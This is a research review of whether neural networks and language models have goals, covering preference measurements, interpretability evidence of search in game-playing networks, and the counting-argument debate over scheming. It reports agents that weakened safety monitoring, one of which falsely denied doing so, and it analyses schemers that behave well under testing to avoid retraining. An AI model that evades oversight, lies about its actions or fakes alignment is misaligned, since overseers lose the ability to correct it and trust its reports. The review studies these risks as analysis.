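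Beliefs are a further unknown. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that they can make a system unpredictable even when an observer knows its goal and its planning is perfect. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. It has correctly learned that the first works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%, so it chooses the second. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything seen so far:

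| | First treatment works | Second treatment works |
|---|---|---|
| Patients so far, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the new drug, on one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the new drug, on the other model | 80% | 40% |

Nobody can tell from the system's past choices which model it has learned, or therefore which treatment it will now prefer. Bellot and colleagues also prove that past behaviour is sometimes enough to rule out a choice. This is more likely when the new condition was already common among earlier patients.

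### What a capable agent must know

Behaviour can reveal much more about what a capable agent has learned. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that act on goals given as instructions. They proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals with many steps, anyone who can give it instructions can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

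Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability each time an agent pushes it. An experimenter tells the agent that it succeeds if it turns left and the door then opens at most *k* times in ten pushes, or if it turns right and the door then opens more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses the more likely option. If the true probability is 0.7, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so with *k* = 6 the agent turns right. It has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so with *k* = 7 the agent turns left. The experimenter can infer from this switch, without watching the door, that it opens about seven times in ten.

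In general, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

where *P* is the true probability, *n* is the number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If *P* is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals with 101 steps and 0.007 for goals with 10,001 steps.

The proof assumed that the agent sees everything relevant and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions, so an agent cannot avoid learning about its world by acting at random. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be perfect at its task while its choices carry no information about these probabilities.

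The theorem shows that behaviour can sometimes establish what a system has learned, whatever the system is made of, which seems to support realism. But it concerns the world model, not the goal. Planning derives behaviour from a goal and a world model, and goal inference derives a goal from behaviour and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive the world model from behaviour and a goal. Because the experimenter supplies every goal, an agent that does whatever people ask could fully meet the theorem's conditions, and its answers would give no evidence of what it would do without instructions.

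They also point out that the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. The information can be recovered from the agent's choices, which meets only the loosest standard for representing something. The theorem also does not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it assumes that the agent competently pursues the goals it receives. Without that assumption, an agent that turns right might expect the door to open often, or it might be bad at judging odds.

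### Do language models have stable preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then gave each outcome an average utility and a spread. If two outcomes differ in average utility by their combined spread, the model should choose the one with the higher average 84% of the time.

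A single ranking of outcomes fitted the larger models' choices well. When they chose between pairs drawn from three outcomes, their preferences were circular less than 1% of the time, meaning that they preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Coin tosses would give circular preferences 25% of the time. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States.

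Coherent choices are weaker evidence of a goal than they may seem, because a program that always picked the option that came first in the alphabet would never make circular choices. A ranking is better evidence if it stays the same when the question changes and also affects the model's other behaviour.

The wording of a question often has a large effect on a model's choice. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a choice between individual and group interests. The models chose one of the options 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), swapping the order of two patients changed a Claude 3.5 model's choice in 36% of cases, but DeepSeek-R1's in only 7%.

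In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues controlled for the order of the options by asking each question both ways round and combining the answers. This removes a bias towards the first option, but it also makes a model that always chooses the first option look indifferent between the two. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that some of the *Utility Engineering* findings disappeared when a model was allowed to answer that it was indifferent. On survey questions, changing the answer format often shifted the models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

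People's choices also change with the wording, so measuring a preference, in people or in language models, requires asking in more than one way. These changes don't show that people want nothing.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They first measured the preferences of seven models and could predict 94% of their further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. Each task had two versions, one in which winning would lead to an outcome the model had ranked high and one in which it would lead to an outcome the model had ranked low. Judges who did not know which version they were reading preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

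The models could have done better work, because their work won 76.8% of comparisons when they were told to try hard. They also took the prize into account. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work done with no cause attached. That effect would be odd if the models did not treat the offer as real. The simplest reading is that the rankings describe how the models answer a certain kind of question and have little influence on how hard they work.

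Models' preferences may still influence other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The models put more weight on the partner's payoff and on the environment in their answers than in the games, but almost no weight on inequality in either. The two methods therefore agree about one preference and disagree about two, which is noticeably less agreement than Perrin found.

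### Unable or unwilling?

A model that fails at a task might not be trying, or might not be able to do it. Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two. Rajcic and Søgaard explain that the method measures the abilities a task requires, works out how well a model with those abilities could do, and compares this with how well it does. Suppose a task has two steps, and a model gets the first right 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time when it does them separately. If it used both abilities fully, it should succeed at the whole task 72% of the time. If it succeeds only 54% of the time, it is using three quarters of its ability.

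*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that goal-directedness differs measurably from plain performance and carries over from one task to another. That is encouraging because a property that carries over is more likely to belong to the model than to the test. But the method depends on listing every ability that matters. If the list omits the ability to keep track of earlier steps, a model that can do each step of a two-step task well but loses track of the first while doing the second would look unwilling rather than unable.

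An experiment by Arghal and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell a goal from a mistake. They asked a language model to move through a grid to a target. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance, as expected if it was aiming at the target. In some grids, the model needed a key to open a door on the way, and it always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it.

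The model might have a weak desire for keys, a mistaken belief that it would need this one, or a habit from training texts in which keys are usually worth picking up. All three could explain the wrong moves. More experiments could help, such as replacing the key with another object that opens doors or telling the model that the key does nothing. If the model still went for the key after being told this, a mistaken belief would become less likely, but a desire and a habit would still be hard to tell apart.

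The same question arises outside the laboratory. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

The agents may have been trying to finish their tasks and treated the monitoring as an obstacle. They may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. Or they may have been trying to avoid oversight, perhaps as part of a longer scheme. The false denial is worrying, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because an agent that only wanted its work to be accepted might also have given a false account of it.

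These explanations predict different behaviour in other situations. An agent that only wants to finish its task should leave the monitoring alone when it isn't in the way. An agent that misunderstood its instructions should stop when someone clearly forbids it to touch the monitoring. If agents weakened the monitoring even when it was no obstacle and they had clear orders not to, a desire to avoid oversight would be the better explanation. If they left the monitoring alone, the result would be less informative, because an agent that wanted to avoid oversight and recognized the test would have a good reason to behave well until the test was over.

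## Has a goal or a search process been found inside a network?

When an agent's behaviour fits several goals, as it did with the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring, researchers can look for the goal inside the network. They have done this mostly with networks that play games, because in a game they know what a plan would look like. They have good evidence that some of these networks search, but much less evidence that any network keeps its goal separate from everything else it has learned.

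### A destination field

An inner optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained network that searches for options that score highly on an objective. In Hubinger and colleagues' definition, this objective must be "explicitly represented within the system". It can differ from the objective that the network's developers used in training.

A car's navigation system searches for a route using a map, a destination and a program that compares routes. If the driver enters a new address, the same map and program produce a route to it. In a 2023 report called *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the part of such a system that holds the goal a "goal slot", and the rest a "goal-pursuing engine". A network that divides neatly into these two parts has "clean" goal-directedness. In a network with "messy" goal-directedness, what looks like a goal comes from many heuristics, impulses and desires,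 each triggered by particular situations, and goals, beliefs and skills may not be separate.

A commuter who turns left at the church and right at the petrol station also gets home every day, but a closed road may leave them stuck. Carlsmith thinks most minds fall somewhere between the commuter and the navigation system. People can plan a task they have never done before, but they also take a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar.

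To show that a network is a clean inner optimizer, researchers would need to find four things:

- **Options:** the network represents actions or outcomes that have not happened yet.
- **Evaluation:** it compares these options, and the comparison affects what it does.
- **A separable objective:** some part of it holds the standard of comparison, apart from its knowledge and its search.
- **Predictable edits:** changing that part changes what the network pursues, and leaves it as competent as before.

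A process that evaluates options counts as search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, but admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

Ordinary talk of goals requires less than this. The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives the example of a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever. If someone moves the lever farther away, the rat will probably walk six, which is enough to say that it is heading for the lever. Saying that the rat makes plans and ranks their outcomes by preferences it represents internally is a much stronger claim. The essay argues that the standard stories of AI takeover depend on AI systems having goals in this stronger sense.

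### Moving the cheese on the map

The maze network's 11 cheese channels seem a promising candidate for where it stores a goal, since editing a single activation there often redirects the mouse. Mini and colleagues call the network's goal representations "retargetable".

However, the channels carry information about where the cheese is, so this edit gives the rest of the network false information. It is like moving a restaurant on the navigation system's map. A driver who has asked for that restaurant will end up somewhere new, even though the destination entered is the same. When the researchers copied in values from a maze with the cheese far from the usual corner, the mouse ignored the false cheese, much as it often ignores real cheese that far away. So the edit did not change the network's tendency to choose between the cheese and the corner.

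Mini and colleagues also tried to change that tendency. They recorded a layer's activations with and without the cheese in the maze, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner, and adding it made the mouse more likely to go there. Both edits worked when applied together.

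Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more often, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner. Both should have happened if these vectors controlled the strength of two goals. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, which again changes the network's information rather than its goal.

Two context-triggered attractions, one to nearby cheese and one to the corner, would explain most of these results, but not how the mouse reaches either place. The mazes have no loops, so only one route leads to any square, and a mouse that simply moved toward the cheese would keep running into dead ends. The network probably works out routes somehow, but these experiments did not test whether it represents different options or compares them.

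### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network suggests moves and a separate program searches through what might follow. People wrote that program, so finding search in it would not be surprising. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network by itself. Without the search program, the network chooses each move in a single pass, and it still reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

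The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles with one winning move and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on the rook move two turns later.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. They took the replacement values from a slightly altered position, such as one with a piece missing. They picked alterations that changed the strong network's answer but made little difference to the weak one, because these should have little effect on simple heuristics.

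Patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, would on average have lowered it only to about 37%.

One attention head also often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero lowered a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect. A probe could read where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights.

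A heuristic that recognized the whole pattern of knight, pawn and rook might also depend on h4. But other attention heads follow how particular pieces move, and the researchers used these to test whether the network computes what the third move leads to. They blocked information leaving the third move's square, but only in the heads for the piece that would be standing there. In 60% of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. Recognizing a stored pattern would not obviously require computing what a rook could attack from a square it has not reached.

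Looking ahead along one line of play is not search, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network considers alternative sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

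### Finding the right move and not playing it

A network can find the winning move through look-ahead and still choose a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) removed the contributions of later layers to see which move the same network would choose if it stopped early. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which the network would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer but did not choose it in the final output, compared with 23,601 that it solved.

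Look-ahead still worked in these "forgotten" puzzles. Future moves still affected the odds of the correct move, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, against 90% for solved puzzles. But 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games, overrides the answer in the last layers. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

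In a general collection of puzzles, the same steering also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. It must therefore do more than recover answers that the last layers suppress, and this additional effect may also explain some of the 71.7%. Still, the experiment is hard to reconcile with a network that is purely a search process or purely a bundle of heuristics. Leela's network seems to have both, with the heuristics sometimes overriding the search.

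This also fits poorly with the idea that the network has a clean objective. The network has a second output that estimates who will win. When the researchers ran it on the positions after the correct move and after the network's preferred move, it rated the correct move's position higher in 97% of the forgotten puzzles. So the network can evaluate each position correctly on its own and still choose the worse move. Changing its preference for safety comes closer to editing a goal than anything in the maze experiments, because it changes what counts in a move's favour. But safety is one consideration among many, and neither the steering nor the look-ahead experiments identified a part of the network that represents winning.

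### Paths that grow from both ends

The clearest case of search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck. Researchers trained a small network to play it, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels and a penalty of 0.1 for every step. The network repeats the same few layers several times before each move, but its designers did not build in a model of the game or a search procedure.

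*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe trained to predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it. Drawn on the board, the probe's predictions form paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, a longer path that works replaces one that would have failed. The paths also become more accurate when the network has extra time before its first move.

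To test whether the network uses these paths, they built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to favour the long one. Edits to the last layer made the player walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Edits of similar size in random directions did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found plans that predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead. But they could not find a value attached to each plan. Extra time also did not help the network most on the levels that would take a standard search program longer. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the best.

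A year later, much of the same team reached a different conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the planning to particular weights. Some of the network's channels each stand for a direction. A high value in a "right" channel at some square means that a box there will go right. The search then works roughly like this:

1. The network marks the first few squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
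2. Other weights extend each path, mostly in a straight line, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. If a path runs into a wall, the value there becomes negative. The weights that extend paths now carry the negative value back along the path and erase part of it, so another path can grow.
4. Where two paths would send the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

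When the researchers removed the weights behind this suppression, both paths stayed active. Erasing what the 59 path channels carried from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The researchers also found the main mechanisms in four more networks that they trained separately.

So this network has options and a way of choosing between them. The earlier study may have missed how the network evaluates plans because it looked for a separate score for each one, while the network seems to use the strength of the path itself.

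Each of these weights follows a simple local rule, such as "if a path goes right here, continue it to the right". This does not show that the network uses only heuristics, because, as Carlsmith notes, all computation consists of smaller steps that do not look goal-directed. More importantly, the rules act on moves that the network has not made, including many that it will never make. A collection of reactions to familiar situations would also be unlikely to carry over to much larger boards. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, yet it could solve a 40 × 40 level once the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4 to keep long paths stable.

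Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that inner optimizers that act in an environment do exist, and they point to a "learned value function" in the path channels. But their own finding about short routes shows that the evidence for an objective is weaker than the evidence for search. The path channels do not subtract anything for longer paths, even though training penalized every step. Instead, the network usually chooses the shorter route because that route is finished first. If each end of a path grows by one square per round, a route of 6 squares joins up after 3 rounds and a route of 10 squares after 5. The researchers used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

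The preference for short routes is therefore like the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early. It is a real and predictable feature of the behaviour, but the network does not store it as a value. The same may be largely true of the aim of getting boxes onto targets, which depends on the weights that start paths at targets and the signals that stop paths there. A false target signal might send a box to the wrong square, as false cheese misdirected the mouse. Making the network keep boxes away from targets would probably require changing many weights together.

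### Rhymes chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme in advance, although it writes one token at a time. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", even though that does not rhyme with "grab it".

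The experiment showed that the model represents possible endings and that the ending affects the words before it, but not how the model chooses between candidates. In one respect, the planned word is more like a destination field than anything in the game networks, because replacing it makes the model use the same writing skill to reach a different ending. But this destination lasts for only one line. The edit also overrode whatever makes the model prefer a rhyme, without changing that preference.

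Two habits, recalling rhymes at the end of a line and writing towards a word once it is active, could explain much of this. The second would have to be very general, since it worked for a word that did not belong in the poem. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt the researchers studied, whereas an account of the weights applies to every input.

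Later work suggests that the result is real but that not every model plans this way. Jatin Nainani and colleagues (2025) gave the same kind of poem to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, and found that it improvised. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The models that could plan had a feature for a coming word, such as "accountant", which made them write "an" instead of "a" before that word. This ability grew with size. In couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

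None of this shows what current AI agents do during tasks that take hours. These agents also write out their reasoning, where they can list and compare options without having to search within a single pass through the network. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern agents internally optimize a goal.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

A different claim is that transformers contain a learning algorithm. Given a few worked examples in a prompt, a language model will often handle the next case correctly, although its weights have not changed. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that, at least for simple tasks, a transformer does this by running gradient descent as it reads the prompt.

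Suppose the prompt gives two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and asks for y when x = 3. Gradient descent could fit a line y = wx, starting from w = 0. With a step size of 0.2, one step on the squared error gives w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6.

A simplified attention layer can get the same answer without computing w. It multiplies the new x by each old x, which gives 3 and 6, then uses these to weight the old answers: 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by 0.2 gives 6 again. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that this works in general for a step of this kind, and that small transformers trained on such problems behaved very much like their construction.

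But the same arithmetic can also be described more modestly, as adding up old answers with more weight on examples that point the same way as the new one. Nothing in the layer computes the squared error or compares different values of w. A single step like this is hardly an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

With more layers, the two descriptions can differ, because repeated gradient descent should improve the prediction at a known rate from layer to layer. Deqing Fu and colleagues (2023) found that transformers trained on linear regression improved faster, at a rate closer to that of Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the error. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues (2023) objected that the original argument relied on unrealistic weights and training. They also found that the output of the language model LLaMA-7B depends on the order of the examples in its prompt, while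 a gradient step on all the examples together gives the same result in any order.

Some small transformers probably use an iterative method to fit data, but it is much less clear that ordinary language models do. Even if they did, the objective would be to fit the examples in the prompt. Taufeeque and colleagues note that this is not the behaviour of an agent, and it has little to do with whether a model pursues outcomes in the world.

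### Can a classifier detect goal-directedness?

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness as a whole instead of looking for the parts of a goal. They compared two ways of producing a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. One picks a reward at random and finds a policy that is nearly optimal for it, and the other picks the policy itself at random. If both sources are equally common and a classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from the first, the policy's goal-directedness score is *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

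In artificial worlds with ten states, the best clue to a policy's goal-directedness score was how often it stayed in the same state. Policies with higher scores stayed put less often and moved to states with more options for where to go next.

In language models, Xu and Rivera looked for a difference in training as a proxy for a difference in goals. They trained some copies of LLaMA-2-7B to predict every token in solutions to maths problems, and others to predict only one random token in each solution. The second group stood in for agents that have to look further ahead because their rewards are rare. A classifier trained on the models' activations could still tell the two groups apart after the models had trained on a different set of maths problems. It also placed models trained on ten tokens per solution between the two groups.

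There is little reason to think the classifier measures goals. A model trained on one random token per solution is still learning to predict the next token, and nothing rewards it for planning towards a distant result. The classifier seems to detect how the model was trained. Even a perfect version would show only that a network has some goal, not which goal it has.

Rajcic and Søgaard object more broadly that networks can implement the same goal in very different ways, so a classifier that works on some may fail on others. They add that a goal may depend partly on the world outside the network. For example, a mouse may be looking for cheese while representing it only as something yellow.

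To support the first objection, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then tried to tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. Their probes did no better than chance. This test cannot support their conclusion that goals are not directly encoded. Running a network on a few inputs would presumably reveal which task it had learned, and the weights determine its outputs, so the weights must contain information that the probes failed to extract. The result is a good reason not to expect a general goal detector that reads raw weights, but it is little evidence on whether careful study of one network could find its goal.

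### Why search is easier to find than a goal

| Network | Options | Evaluation | Separable objective | Heuristics as a rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Not tested | Not tested | Edits mostly change information about the cheese | Good, except for route-finding |
| Leela | Future moves, probably in several lines | Some | None found | Good for the last layers, poor for look-ahead |
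| Sokoban | Competing paths | The stronger path wins | Spread over many weights | Poor, unless the rules can act on imagined moves |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Possible rhymes | Not shown | A planned word, for one line | Fair |
| Transformers fitting a line | None found | None found | None found | Weighted averaging explains a single step equally well |

One likely reason for the gaps in the objective column is that most of these networks didn't need a separate slot to store a goal. A navigation system has a destination field because drivers want to go to different places. The Sokoban network always had to put boxes on targets, so training could build that aim into the weights that start, extend and stop paths, and a separate slot would have brought no extra reward.

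Language models are different because each prompt can set a new task. Carlsmith expects that AI systems that do many kinds of work as well as people will be able to reason about how to do whatever task they are given. If so, they need somewhere to keep the current task, and researchers might well find a part that works like a destination field. But its content would come from the user, so finding it would not show whether the model also has lasting aims of its own. Any such aims could still be messy.

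To look for a lasting aim, researchers would need a stricter version of the maze experiments. They would have to change what the network pursues without changing its information about the world, then check that it pursues the new aim competently in situations they had not used to design the edit. They could practise on networks in which they had planted an objective.

In a messy network, this experiment might fail even if the network's behaviour were strongly goal-directed. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people applying for a job on a factory farm, one who loves the work and one who is an animal rights advocate planning to donate the wages to animal charities. The advocate will probably do the job worse, however hard they try, because compassion affects what they notice and how they handle the animals. If a network's aims and skills are mixed together like this, changing its aims would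 also damage its skills, and researchers could easily mistake a changed goal for a broken network.

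## Is there a fact about what a language model wants?

An AI system with a goal its developers did not intend might behave well during training so that they don't change the goal, then act on it later. Researchers call this scheming. A 2024 dispute about the likelihood of scheming became a dispute about whether networks have underlying goals at all.

### The counting argument

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* sets out an argument for expecting models to scheme. Suppose developers reward a model for being helpful. A model that cares about being helpful will earn a high reward, but so will one that wants to cover the Earth in statues, if it realizes that the developers would retrain an unhelpful model. Almost any long-term goal could lead a model to scheme in this way, whereas being honestly helpful requires a fairly specific goal. Most of the goals that earn a high reward therefore lead to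 scheming, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answered with a parody. Researchers had trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples, and such networks do learn to add new numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) different functions fit all the examples. If training picked one of these at random, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any new sum right.

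Networks can memorize their training examples and fail on everything else. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced some that did this by rewarding networks for doing badly on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data and little better than chance elsewhere. Ordinary training passed close to them but ended at a network that was right 98.5% of the time on new data.

Belrose and Pope conclude that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability when one has no reason to favour any. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), a post that revived the dispute, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random straight line across a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral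 triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle.

One reader objected that almost any probability distribution over goals makes friendly ones very unlikely. The post's author replied that hardly any of the possible organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse have legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The author still thinks that counting possible goals provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how developers train these systems. That seems right, since neither side knows which goals training favours.

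### Counting weights instead of functions

Critics replied that the parody should count settings of a network's weights instead of functions, because training sets the weights and many settings can compute the same function. Suppose a network's weights amount to 1,000 bits. If a table of memorized answers takes up 600 bits, the other 400 can take any value, so 2⁴⁰⁰ networks contain the table. If a rule for addition takes up only 100 bits, 2⁹⁰⁰ networks contain the rule. By this count, networks that generalize vastly outnumber networks that memorize, which fits researchers' observation that trained networks tend to generalize. Evan Hubinger, who was lead author on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, defended this kind of count.

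John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed that Belrose and Pope had refuted a common but mediocre version of the argument, but thought a better one survived. Wentworth had given it earlier in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). If training favours compact solutions, a network that faces many different problems should learn one general method for solving them. Such a method breaks problems into parts. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it might first plan a drive to Sacramento. Using the same planner for both drives is more compact, and a planner that accepts any destination has something like a goal slot.

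This is a reason to expect a slot for a goal, but not to expect any particular goal in it. Wentworth also doubted, with low confidence, that a general planner is the compact solution for current kinds of network. The Sokoban network had a planner that worked on much larger boards, yet researchers found no separate place where its goal was stored.

Steven Byrnes tried to argue from a network having a slot for a goal to which goal fills it. "The goal is" takes fewer bits to write than "the goal is helpfulness", and if random leftover bits fill the slot, the result will almost never be helpfulness. But training acts on the contents of the slot whenever they affect the reward. Byrnes answers that they don't affect it if the system is a capable enough schemer, because such a system gives the right answers whatever its goal. The argument therefore assumes that the system could scheme before training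 had shaped its goal.

Carlsmith himself replied that success at avoiding memorization is weak evidence about scheming. If Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, someone who knows nothing about his tastes should think he quite likely ate at a Chinese restaurant. Learning that Bob once played golf in a town with many more cinemas than golf courses should not change this estimate much. A network that memorizes behaves erratically on new examples, whereas a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards. Critics of the counting argument need to identify something that training favours and schemers lack.

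Belrose and Pope suggest some candidates. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching. Belrose and Pope also think that scheming requires long chains of reasoning, which are hard to fit into a network. The second point is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before they act. The tendency to learn simple functions also depends on the network's design. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on evidence that this tendency comes from rectifier activation functions, and they use training to find others that favour more complex solutions.

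The parody defeats the strict counting argument, because the number of possible goals does not determine how probable each one is. It does not show that scheming is unlikely, let alone that the probability of it emerging spontaneously is 0.1% or less, as Belrose and Pope estimate.

### Does the goal come before the behaviour?

Belrose and Pope also answer people who still want to count goals. Such people could appeal to the philosopher Michael Huemer, who restricts the principle of indifference to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If a goal slot explains everything else a network does, one could apply the principle to goals but not to behaviour, and the parody would no longer work. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are fundamental in this sense "goal realism". They defend goal reductionism instead, the view that a network learns many heuristics, which people sometimes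 summarize as a goal.

Goal realism in this sense is a stronger claim than realism about goals in general, because it requires a separate part of the network to hold the goal.

One of their examples is a hospital planning system. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. With enough proposals, it might pick a plan in which staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It probably wouldn't pick a plan to blackmail the administrator into cancelling all surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training data would give that plan an extremely low score. So even a system with an explicit internal objective doesn't necessarily pursue what the objective's name suggests.

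That is a good reason to be careful about naming the objective, but the system still has one. The classifier's score is a definite part of the system, and replacing the classifier would change the plans. A realist can say that the system selects for low scores and that "it wants to avoid lawsuits" describes this poorly.

Belrose and Pope also discuss Fodor's frog, which snaps at flies. In its usual surroundings, snapping at small black dots would catch just as many flies, so evolution could not have selected for one aim over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for natural selection. They think it shows that the frog has no precise inner aim. It may show only that the frog has an imprecise aim, since "flies or small black dots" still excludes a great deal.

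Carlsmith replied that some goals plainly explain behaviour. A person who buys a flight to New York represents being in New York and buys the ticket because it will get them there. If a model reasoned strategically about goals it represented, those goals would explain its behaviour in the same way. Carlsmith accepts that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a weaker sense.

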